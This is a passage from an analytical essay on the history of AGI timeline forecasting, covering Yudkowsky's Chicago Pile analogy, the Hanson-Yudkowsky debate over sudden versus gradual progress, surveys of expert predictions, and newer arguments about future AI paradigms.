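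Yudkowsky concluded that the speed of research on a technology is weak evidence of how fast the technology will work, just as the years spent on nuclear physics did not determine the speed of a chain reaction. He also concluded that a small, steady change can have a huge effect at a threshold. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process runs out, but if it leads to 1.0006, the process keeps growing. The physicists had passed their threshold by stacking uranium layer by layer, not by suddenly adding a great deal of it.

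Both points are about what happens after a threshold, so they support the idea that progress would be explosive afterwards, but they do not help to date the threshold. If physicists had needed ninety years instead of nine to build the pile, it would have behaved the same way once they finished. The comparison is therefore a reply to people who infer from slow research that AGI would improve slowly, but not to those who infer that AGI is far off.

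The pile was also much less sudden for the people building it than for the rest of the world. Fermi and Leo Szilard's group built several small piles at Columbia University in 1940 and 1941, and according to *The atomic bomb* (2026), roughly three years of reactor research preceded the Chicago pile. The 1941 test piles indicated that a reactor would not run at any size, mainly because the graphite was impure. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) reports that the value of k available for a large pile later reached 1.04, which made a working reactor possible.

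Fermi then predicted when the growing pile would reach the threshold. After each new layer, his team measured the neutrons at the centre with indium foil, which becomes radioactive when neutrons strike it. He plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the pile could sustain a reaction, and extended the curve. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (2021) describes how later experimenters in the Manhattan Project used the same general method. *Piles of piles* (2020) recounts that by late November, Fermi knew the 56th layer would be enough.

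An outsider who only asked whether a reactor existed would have seen no progress until that December afternoon, but Fermi had a better measure, which showed steady progress. The equivalent for AI would be the number of further improvements that each improvement causes. Nobody had measured this in 2006, so neither Yudkowsky nor his opponents could show how close AI was to the threshold. The main point of *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* is the lack of theory, since people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood chain reactions.

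Even a good theory can miss something. The thermonuclear bomb that American scientists exploded in the Castle Bravo test was three times as powerful as they expected because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would not react.

The Chicago pile grew slowly enough for people to control because it could not keep going without late neutrons. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when an atom splits, but about 0.65 percent come later, often after several seconds. At a k of 1.0006, a reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. The pile doubled every two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, which is slow for a nuclear process. If k had been about 1.0065, the instant neutrons would have been enough to sustain the reaction, and it would have grown too quickly for anyone to intervene.

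An AI that improves itself might also have to wait for slow steps, such as long experiments or the construction of new computers, which would limit its pace even if it thought very quickly. In a pile, each fission releases about the same number of neutrons as the last, but improvements to an AI may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. The equivalent of k could then fall below 1 again.

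Passing the threshold did not make the reactor useful at once. When Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes, he estimated its power at half a watt. At the same rate of growth, it would have reached a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, in about another hour if it had not overheated first.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI might seem to arrive abruptly even without self-improvement. People think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, he argued, when the two are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI improving steadily might look stupid for decades and then pass the whole human range within about a month. He did not find this exact scenario plausible, because he did not expect steady improvement. Chess programs took decades to cross the human range, which suggests a further problem with the scenario.

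### Slow progress and the invention of flight

In January 2008, the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod's blog, *The Early Days of a Better Nation*, carried a letter from someone who had watched one AI project after another fail. The correspondent thought researchers were no closer to human-level AI than they had been in the 1950s, but he rejected the philosophical arguments that it was impossible. He wrote that only technical developments would decide the matter.

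The same month, the economist Robin Hanson asked the "agi" mailing list for the best arguments against his impression, from ten years as an AI researcher, that progress towards hand-written AI was very slow. He was writing an article on the singularity for the magazine IEEE Spectrum and wanted arguments that should convince a broad academic audience, not just people who already expected faster progress. He expected whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's structure into software in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, to come first if it became feasible within the next century.

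Richard Loosemore, who had spoken at the 2006 workshop, replied that progress had been slow because of an obstacle that researchers could remove. He thought an intelligent system was probably complex, in the sense that some of its low-level mechanisms would be essential to its intelligence but have no visible connection to its overall behaviour. If so, researchers could not work out the right mechanisms by mathematics alone. They would have to study human thinking closely and find them by experiment.

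Loosemore said that AI researchers resisted this conclusion because they were mathematicians at heart. He thought that a group that accepted it might progress at a completely different rate from that of the previous fifty years. He said that he had begun such work and that human-level AGI might come in the next decade. He added that he would have agreed with the sceptics if he had not had this explanation for the slow progress.

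Loosemore was right that past progress may be a poor guide if a field changes its methods. But almost anyone with a new method can say the same, and most new methods fail. Readers in 2008 needed evidence that his worked, and the main result he offered was a forthcoming paper on how to interpret brain scans. He had not built a program that could do something earlier programs could not.

Later events support part of his argument. AI progress sped up after the field changed its methods, and large neural networks have the property he described, since it is hard to see how any one connection contributes to what they do. But researchers did not build these networks by reconstructing human psychology, and the ten years he mentioned passed without AGI.

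Yudkowsky also replied to the part of Hanson's request that used whole brain emulation as the reference point. He could think of no case in which people had first reproduced a useful natural effect by copying biology in detail, without understanding how the effect worked. Cars do not copy the chemistry of horses, and sonar does not copy that of bats. In each case, he argued, people first understood the principle and then designed their own machine.

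Yudkowsky then compared AI to flight. Someone in 1880 had no good way to tell whether powered aircraft would fly before 1900, but could reasonably have guessed that the first successful aircraft would not copy a bird's muscles, tendons and flapping wings. He likewise expected people to build AI before they emulated a brain. He argued that earlier failures did not count strongly against this, because people had also failed repeatedly to fly. He said that none of this meant AI would come quickly.

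The comparison is about which technology comes first, so it gives a date only when combined with another forecast. For example, if brain emulation became possible in 2100 and AI had to come first, AI would arrive before 2100. Yudkowsky had no comparable argument for 2020 or any other early year.

His claim about understanding has not held up well for AI. Engineers know how to train a large neural network, but they often can't explain how the trained network produces a particular answer. They built these networks without copying a brain in detail or first working out the principles of intelligence, a third possibility that his examples from the history of technology left out.

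Kassan had used flight to argue the opposite. He wrote that within fifty years of the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, there were helicopters, airlines and jets, and pilots had broken the sound barrier. Fifty years of AI, he argued, had produced only promises and failures. But he counted from the first success for flight and from the first attempts for AI. A fair comparison would include the years of failed flying machines before 1903, and on that basis fifty years without success is not unusual.

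Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject of sudden progress in a debate in late 2008, which they later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

### McDermott and Goertzel on Kurzweil

A similar dispute appeared in the academic journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil's book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), and Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Proulx (2007), summarising Goertzel's paper, lists three of McDermott's objections: that Kurzweil had not proved that a singularity was near, that a scanned brain running on a computer would not explain how intelligence works, and that machines could not go on increasing their abilities without limit.

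The objection that Kurzweil had not proved his date is correct, but a lack of proof doesn't make the date improbable. A working copy of a brain would be an AGI whether or not anyone understood it, so McDermott's point about understanding applies to what happens afterwards, when people or machines try to improve the copy. Even if AI could not improve forever, it would still change the world if its limit were well above human ability.

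Goertzel rejected McDermott's case against self-improving AI, but he also thought Kurzweil was too confident and would have preferred predictions with a stated range of uncertainty. He recommended working out many different scenarios because AGI's future was so hard to predict. These included steady progress, a dead end and several kinds of singularity. He considered Kurzweil's scenario, in which AI comes from copying the brain, one plausible case among others. His view was close to Yudkowsky's criticism, although he did not regard the detail in Kurzweil's scenario as a fault.

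Goertzel's alternative was to teach AI systems in online virtual worlds. For example, talking parrots in Second Life could learn language from thousands of users. The system would lack many of a child's inborn abilities but would have far more teachers. He thought this might lead to human-level AI before anyone could emulate a whole brain. He called progress on AGI in the near future reasonably likely and thought that people then alive might see AGI itself, but he could show only that his route was possible. The virtual parrots never became an AGI. Later AI systems did learn language from a vast number of people, though mostly from text those people had already written.

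### The surveys

Surveys from these years give some idea of how common short timelines were. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel carried out one at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in March 2009. They reported the results in *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (2010), which also describes two earlier surveys. AI Impacts gives further details of the latest two of these three surveys in *AGI-09 Survey* and *Klein AGI Survey*.

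| Survey | Respondents | Event | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | Hand-picked academic AI researchers, mostly not working on AGI | Computers can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years away, 41% said never |
| Bruce Klein, 2007 | 888 people who answered online | AI surpasses human-level intelligence | About half said before 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at the conference | AI passes a Turing test | Median dates: 10% chance by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |

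Very different groups gave very different answers. At AI@50, 82 percent of the academics thought human-level AI was more than fifty years away or impossible. At AGI-09, half the participants gave at least even odds that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2040. AI Impacts points out that people who attend a conference on building AGI probably tend to believe it is achievable fairly soon. Klein, who had directed the AGI institute behind the 2006 workshop, collected 888 responses from what he called "friends", so the responses are not a sample of any known population.

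The survey at AGI-09 asked separately about four milestones: passing a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation; doing as well as a third-grade pupil; producing Nobel-quality science; and surpassing humans. Some participants asked which version of the Turing test was meant, and the researchers suggested a one-hour conversation, because a simple chatbot might get through five minutes. Passing would not necessarily make a machine an AGI. Participants disagreed about the order of the milestones but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others. One thought that Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, since a machine passing as human would have to hide its strengths and imitate human weaknesses.

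Even so, the AGI-09 results show that the confident forecasts were unusual within the AGI community itself. Voss had unconditionally predicted AGI in less than ten years, while the typical participant gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would pass a Turing test within eleven years. The participants' forecast is hard to refute, because they considered it much more likely that no machine would pass by 2020. If the conversational skill of language models in the mid-2020s counts as a pass, it came between the dates by which they thought a pass had a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance.

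Goertzel's early dates had depended on money, and the survey also weakens that assumption. The researchers asked participants to imagine $100 billion a year in funding, though a typing error turned this into $1 billion for some. The predictions moved by only a few years. Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few capable people, and several thought that so much money would slow the work by drawing scholars into administration. Goertzel and colleagues considered these answers sincere, because the participants would have been the first to benefit from the money.

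### Hinton's paper of 2006

During these debates about timelines, a line of research that led to modern AI began to revive. In July 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. Researchers had long been able to train neural networks, but those with many layers often learned poorly. Hinton's group trained theirs one layer at a time, with each layer learning to represent patterns in the output of the layer below it, and then adjusted the whole network.

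They tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.25 percent of the test images, compared with 1.4 percent for a leading rival method. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and about 1.7 million connections. Kassan wrote in the same year that a typical artificial network had no more than 64 inputs and usually about a hundred connections at most.

The paper helped renew interest in deep networks, though researchers later found ways to train them without its layer-by-layer method. Large companies eventually adopted deep networks. Communications of the ACM describes a boom in machine learning that soon outgrew the AI boom of the 1980s, as Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on acquisitions and research teams.

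There is little sign that the people debating timelines noticed the paper. Kassan's article, Mahoney's reply and Loosemore's message do not mention it. Yudkowsky's draft chapter compared early hopes for layered neural networks to alchemy, because the people who held them could not explain precisely why such a network should become intelligent. At AGI-09, neural networks were one of several approaches participants could choose. None of the specific approaches had more than a few strong supporters, and probability theory had the most. Participants largely agreed that a design combining many methods was more promising, which was also Goertzel's view.

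Judging the claims more accurately would have been hard at the time. An improvement of 0.15 percentage points in reading digits was no reason to expect AGI soon, and researchers reported similar gains with other methods. The importance of the work became clear only after researchers had trained much larger networks on much more data.

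## One missing insight or many small ones: a dispute from 1998 to 2026

If AI lacks only one important insight, whoever finds it might turn a weak technology into AGI within months. If it needs thousands of small improvements, progress will probably be gradual, and competing projects will stay close together. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky were already arguing about this in September 1998 on Extropians, a futurist mailing list.

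### Breakthroughs and bottlenecks

Yudkowsky was designing a "seed AI", a program that would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) predicted that such a program would alternate between sudden leaps and long periods of little progress. It would improve rapidly as long as each gain in intelligence made it good enough to find the next one, and otherwise stall until people improved it or gave it more computing power. He made much the same point nine years later using the example of the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor.

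Hanson drew three lessons from how humans had become more capable. People make the easiest large improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, which offsets the advantage of being smarter. The world economy improves as a whole, and no person or group improves alone. Large, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. He thought researchers had learned similar lessons from writing AI programs, and he asked why an isolated program should find a long series of large, easy improvements.

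Yudkowsky replied that evolution and AI research had both advanced through occasional breakthroughs separated by long quiet periods. He named five breakthroughs in AI: the speech program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy program Copycat, and EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules. He dismissed most of the rest as failures. He conceded that progress could be slow where researchers had the right principles but not enough computing power, as in speech recognition.

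Hanson argued that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, a researcher could write them on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This was clearly untrue, so he concluded that programmers must depend on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky responded by summarising each of his five breakthroughs in a sentence. He pointed out that the central idea of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand.

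That answers the test, since an insight can be short and still hard to use. But much of Hanson's point still holds. If an insight is useful only to people with years of other knowledge, a team that finds it still needs that knowledge.

Hanson accepted that there had been breakthroughs in history, but said that they had changed growth rates and not levels. The Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, did not become a hundred times more numerous within a few years. To see the difference, suppose that a quantity doubles every 20 years until a breakthrough shortens this to two years:

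| Time after the breakthrough | Old growth rate | New growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | no change | no change |
| 1 year | 3.5% higher | 41% higher |
| 10 years | 1.4 times as high | 32 times as high |

Progress does not jump on the day itself, but the first year brings as much of it as the previous ten. Hanson's distinction therefore rules out a sudden arrival only if the new growth rate is fairly modest. He had support from human history, in which growth stayed fairly modest even after its rate rose sharply, but he had no direct evidence about machines.

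Yudkowsky thought the comparison with humans failed because humans had not redesigned their own brains. Evolution made humans smarter, which sped up culture and population growth but not evolution itself. For a self-improving AI he wrote y′ = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. This equation allows almost any speed. If the rate is proportional to the level, growth is exponential, but if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, growth slows down. Yudkowsky said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation. His forecast depended on how he imagined his design would work, and nobody could test that without building it.

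### Humans and other apes

The two men returned to the subject in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. At the end of May, a few months after asking the "agi" mailing list for arguments against his pessimism, Hanson described what he called the standard view among experienced AI researchers. They thought AI mainly needed a great many little innovations, and that they had a rough sense of how many remained and how quickly people could find them. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would have led an observer of evolution to rule out humans. His argument runs roughly as follows:

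1. Human brains differ from those of other apes through a comparatively small amount of evolution.
2. Humans nevertheless gained an enormous advantage, including abilities such as building space shuttles, for which evolution had never selected.
3. A small change can have such wide effects only if intelligence depends on a few deep principles.
4. AI researchers may therefore lack only a few such principles, and a small team that found the last one could suddenly move far ahead.

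The change in the brain probably did not produce the advantage by itself. Anatomically modern humans lived for a very long time without farming, writing or machines. A person who grew up with no language and nobody to learn from could not build a bicycle, let alone a space shuttle. The decisive change may have been an ability to learn from other people, which let small inventions accumulate over thousands of generations. If so, there was one deep insight, as Yudkowsky thought, but most of its value came from the slow accumulation Hanson described.

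People have already written down much of the knowledge they have accumulated, so an AI that gained the ability to learn from it could acquire it far more quickly than early humans could develop it. This makes the comparison somewhat more favourable to Yudkowsky.

The comparison gives less support to the idea that AI was close to the last step. Early humans inherited vision, memory, movement and social skills that had evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky himself compared the AI of 2008 to evolution before humans, because each specialised skill still took researchers a great deal of work. One more insight might be enough for a machine that already had all the abilities of a chimpanzee, but nobody had built such a machine. Paul Christiano later also objected that evolution had not been selecting for skill with technology.

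### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened the main debate in November with an imaginary company called UberTool. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate, the company plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better tools, and keep them secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

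He compared it with a real case. In 1962 the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing, email, hypertext (the system of links that the web later used) and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone. Yet his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s.

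Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Effective tools, he wrote, also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of makers and users. His argument against a sudden breakthrough by one team has this structure:

1. In most fields, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and useful knowledge takes time to accumulate.
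2. AI resembles those fields.
3. Small improvements come from many people and spread among competing projects.
4. One small team is therefore unlikely to reach AGI far ahead of everyone else.

Engelbart's failure is good evidence that useful tools and early insight do not guarantee rapid progress. But his tools only helped people write, share and find information. They did not think, and human engineers still had to make every improvement. Yudkowsky believed that human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not because of differences in how much earlier successes helped to win later ones and how quickly a competitor's results improved the competitor itself. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

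Hanson allowed that one competitor could win everything, since the form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all others. But farming and industry brought much smaller differences between winners and losers, which he attributed mainly to information becoming easier to copy. His third premise is therefore weakest for a team that keeps its work secret, although such a team also gives up outsiders' small improvements.

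### Large and small advances in research

The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI resembles other fields, and Hanson later looked for a way to test that claim. He calls progress "lumpy" if much of it comes in a few large pieces. In 2018 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games and played better than earlier versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky considered it strong evidence for his side, since a new method had made all human knowledge of the game unnecessary. Hanson replied that one large advance is little evidence of how often such advances happen, just as one big earthquake should not greatly change an estimate of how common they are. He said two in a row would be stronger evidence.

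He suggested using the number of times researchers cite a paper as a rough measure of its importance. To compare fields of different sizes, one divides each paper's citations by the field's average:

relative citations = citations of the paper ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

An analysis in the journal *Science* found that citations in most fields follow nearly the same distribution. It is close to lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. Hanson argued that if machine learning were much lumpier than other fields, its citations should be more unequal, and he expected that they were not. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks that academic progress is not lumpy in any field by this measure, and that human-level AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning.

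Even an ordinary field can have a few papers that matter far more than the rest. If citations follow a lognormal distribution whose natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.1, for example, the top 1 percent of papers get about 11 percent of citations, and the top 10 percent get about 43 percent. If the contributions of AI papers follow a similar curve, most contribute little and a few contribute a great deal. This supports Hanson's claim that AI is a normal field more than it supports a general claim that large advances are unimportant.

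Hanson also noted that citations might reflect only a paper's rank in its field. The best paper of the year might receive a similar share of citations whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second best. He thought it would be surprising if this explained the pattern, and suggested looking at the value of patents too. Companies may also keep important work secret, which would prevent outsiders from citing it.

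Many small advances can also produce a sudden result. None of the improvements that led to the first atomic bomb caused a nuclear explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from zero to about 22 kilotons. Citations could show a steady flow of modest papers right up to such a jump.

In the same conversation, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He added that researchers had no good sense of how much work remained, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of a century. He also thought the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones, but it has since become far larger.

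### Sudden theorems and algorithms

Luke Muehlhauser, then a prominent writer on AI risk, expected scientists and governments to recognise gradually that AGI was coming, but in *Will AGI surprise the world?* he saw a worrying chance that it would arrive "out of nowhere". Mathematicians sometimes prove an important theorem suddenly after decades of failure, and a single idea sometimes makes a calculation 20 orders of magnitude faster, enough to reduce three trillion years to about a second.

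These examples show that the solution to an intellectual problem can arrive all at once, but not that it has immediate practical consequences. A reader replied that the first serious algorithm for a task often brings an enormous speedup, but usually for a task of little economic importance, because otherwise someone would have written one sooner. He also suspected that theorems arrive suddenly mainly because they are small enough for one person to prove, which would be unlikely if many people cared about the result. He could not think of any such theoretical work that had been useful immediately, though he admitted he did not fully understand why this was so rare.

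The argument from economic importance gives good reason to expect few large, easy gains in a field full of well-funded competitors. It was weaker for AGI when few people worked on it, and it does not apply to an idea that is hard to find however much people spend. Theorems also differ from AI systems because a proof is complete once someone has written it down. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 notes that a new insight in AI still has to go through engineering and scaling. That work gives outsiders time to notice, unless the computers and most of the engineering already exist.

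### The evidence from large neural networks

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky backed the method that produced modern AI. Yudkowsky included neural networks in his 1998 list, but in 2007 he compared early hopes for layered networks to alchemy. Hanson defended Lenat's Cyc in the 2008 debate. He found it reasonable to think that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that people should therefore enter knowledge by hand until a system could learn for itself. By 2011 he acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind.

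Large language models support Hanson's view that content is important. They became useful after developers trained them on a huge amount of human writing, with far more computing power than Yudkowsky had expected to matter. No small team used a clever design to get far ahead of everyone else. The transformer, the type of network behind these models, appeared in 2017, and competing laboratories adopted it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a great many small changes.

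Other facts support Yudkowsky. One general method, without knowledge entered by hand, works for translation, programming, conversation and many other tasks. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who concludes from deep learning that a network trained on a whole task works better than a system assembled from designed parts. Hanson thinks people exaggerate this. He points out that the best learning systems already have a lot of internal structure, and he expects much larger ones to need more.

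Hanson's one-page test gives a mixed result for language models. A short guide could explain how a transformer works and how to train one, but its reader would still be far from able to build a leading model, which takes large data centres and many specialised engineers. Some defenders of Yudkowsky reply that researchers in 2008 would have advanced further with today's papers than with today's chips. If so, ideas were the main thing missing, but nobody can test the claim.

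Progress so far best fits a case Yudkowsky described as an exception in 1998, in which the principles are right but the computers are too slow. Researchers had the basic idea of a neural network decades before they could train a large one. The transformer and other later ideas also mattered, but much of the progress came from more computing power and data. Hanson has so far been closer to the truth about how progress would arrive, since it has been fairly gradual and many groups have shared in it, while Yudkowsky has been closer about whether one simple method could learn many different skills.

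### A learning algorithm in the brain

Some researchers think the most important insight needed for AGI is still missing from language models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never become AGI. By AGI he means a system that could, for instance, found a company and make it earn a billion dollars a year without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different and much more efficient kind of learning algorithm.

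Byrnes's main evidence is the cerebral cortex, which contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He believes they all run much the same learning algorithm, which starts with almost no knowledge. The brain's design has to fit into human DNA, and relatively little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design have learned to farm, do science and fly to the moon. Scientists have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program with similar abilities, so he concludes that an important algorithm remains undiscovered.

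Byrnes guesses that AGI based on this algorithm could learn from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power used to train language models in 2022. Once the new approach did anything that seemed clearly relevant to AGI, he expects developers would need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The widely read scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence to take zero to two calendar years, even if AI does no research on itself. But he thinks AGI is probably still 5 to 25 years away.

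The brain shows that a better learning algorithm is possible, since a child learns to speak from far less language than a language model needs. It does not show that the last part of the work would be quick. Byrnes compares the new approach to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself. He says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, and very little more to go far beyond it. Language models learn mainly by imitating people, which he thinks gives them useful abilities early but limits how far they can go. He thinks an algorithm that reached human understanding without imitation should be able to keep improving.

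AlphaZero could play a huge number of games quickly, and the rules determined exactly who had won. Someone learning to run a company or cure a disease may wait months to find out whether a decision was right. Byrnes expects training a new system from scratch to adult human level to take only a couple of weeks. If the system needs much real-world experience, that estimate is too short.

He also considers the objection that someone would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He agrees that valuable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but cites wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and perhaps nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. Some mathematical problems remain unsolved despite large rewards, and their solutions may be simple. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden, but they do not make it likely that a particular one exists.

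One critic replied that language models also have a fairly simple core, yet took many years of research and development. Developers might also combine the new algorithm with existing language models or train it partly on human examples, which would make it useful earlier and progress smoother. Byrnes argues that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. In a note added in July 2026, he attributes the long series of improvements to language models partly to their dependence on data and computing power, and he expects brain-like AI to need much less of both. His forecast of a jump therefore depends heavily on his estimate of computing needs, which nobody can check until someone finds the algorithm.

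### The next paradigm

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches a different conclusion from a similar starting point in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He addresses people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic approach. He argues that even if AGI does need a new paradigm, that paradigm might come soon.

Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so he expects the next advance of similar importance in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects the next advance of that size in about 16 years. Because either wait could be much shorter or longer, he estimates a 25 percent chance of an advance as important as transformers within three years, and the same chance of one as important as deep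 learning within five.

One can derive these figures by assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point between the last breakthrough and the next. If the last one happened a years ago, then:

chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The same formula gives the chance for a single year, which Alexander does not state:

| Size of the advance needed | Years since the last one | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
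|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 9 | 10% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 6% | 24% | 38% |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 1% | 7% | 13% |

These are the chances that someone will find a new paradigm. The chance of AGI must be lower, because the new paradigm might be the wrong one, AGI might need several, and developers would need time to make it work. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. Since the large data centres now exist, he thinks a laboratory could quickly train a model the size of a human brain with a new method.

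The estimate also depends on which past event one counts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes a gap of 43 years between 1967 and 2010, and a gap of two years between chatbots and models trained to reason step by step. Scientists have studied the brain for more than a century without finding the algorithm that Byrnes expects, so the formula gives that discovery a chance of less than 1 percent a year. One of Byrnes's critics made a similar point without the calculation. He saw no strong reason to expect a much better approach within five or ten years if language models stopped short of AGI.

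Alexander considers his estimates cautious, because the number of AI researchers has grown rapidly and AI systems may soon contribute more to the work. But the additional researchers may all be doing the same thing. By his own account, leading laboratories have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm as long as larger language models keep improving. If that improvement stopped, he thinks they would try the alternatives they already had and within months find one that worked, which assumes that a suitable idea is already available.

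Alexander thinks the new paradigm would probably continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate, rather than cause a jump. The change could be more sudden if the new method were much more efficient than the old one. Laboratories could then run it immediately on machines already built for language models, and its first large version might be far ahead of the trend.

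## How often past forecasts came true and past technologies jumped

Scott Alexander's estimate of when the next AI paradigm will arrive depends on the dates of a few earlier advances. Two larger records are also relevant to whether AGI could arrive suddenly. People have been predicting dates for AGI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. AI Impacts has collected cases in which a technology improved suddenly, which gives a rough idea of how often that happens.

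### The first forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a 1957 talk that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He expected the range of problems they could handle to grow "in a visible future" until it matched the range of the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and write music that critics took seriously. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

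Muehlhauser (2016) traced this and other early predictions to their original sources in a review for the Open Philanthropy Project, which funds research on risks from AI. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant AGI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But Simon was discussing which work would be cheaper to leave to people, and a machine may be able to do a job but cost too much to use. No machine in 1980 came close to fulfilling the prediction on either reading.

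The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts, with different dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years away. In 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

The shortest forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. Muehlhauser also found obvious errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. His colleague John McCarthy was more careful, saying in 1977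 that it would take between five and 500 years.

The famous optimists expected faster progress than most of their peers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence, 27 percent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. The first group was wrong. The second group's range ended in 2022, when language models met at most a loose definition of AGI.

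Muehlhauser found that most of the exaggerated hopes for AGI dated from 1956 to 1973, although critics often say that AI researchers have promised human-level machines again and again. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. In 1984 senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn their colleagues against promising too much.

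A careful reader in the 1960s could have found good reasons for doubt. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI methods of the time, and Muehlhauser judged his criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 the mathematician Claude Shannon had suggested that recognising patterns might need a new type of computer, in which parts worked together in groups and no single part had a simple function. However, Muehlhauser is not sure he would have found Dreyfus convincing without hindsight.

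### Ninety-five dated predictions

By 2018 people had made around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, according to a count that *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) cites. The best-known analysis of such predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), used a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

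To compare the predictions, Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligence, he used their dates unchanged. Phrases such as "within 100 years" required judgement, because they can mean a range or an end date. Reading that phrase as a range gives a date fifty years earlier than reading it as an end date.

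The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. About a third of the predictions gave a date 16 to 25 years away (21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert). They concluded that experts preferred dates about twenty years away and did no better than anyone else. A popular explanation is that such dates let forecasters seem to be working on something important without having to face failure during their careers.

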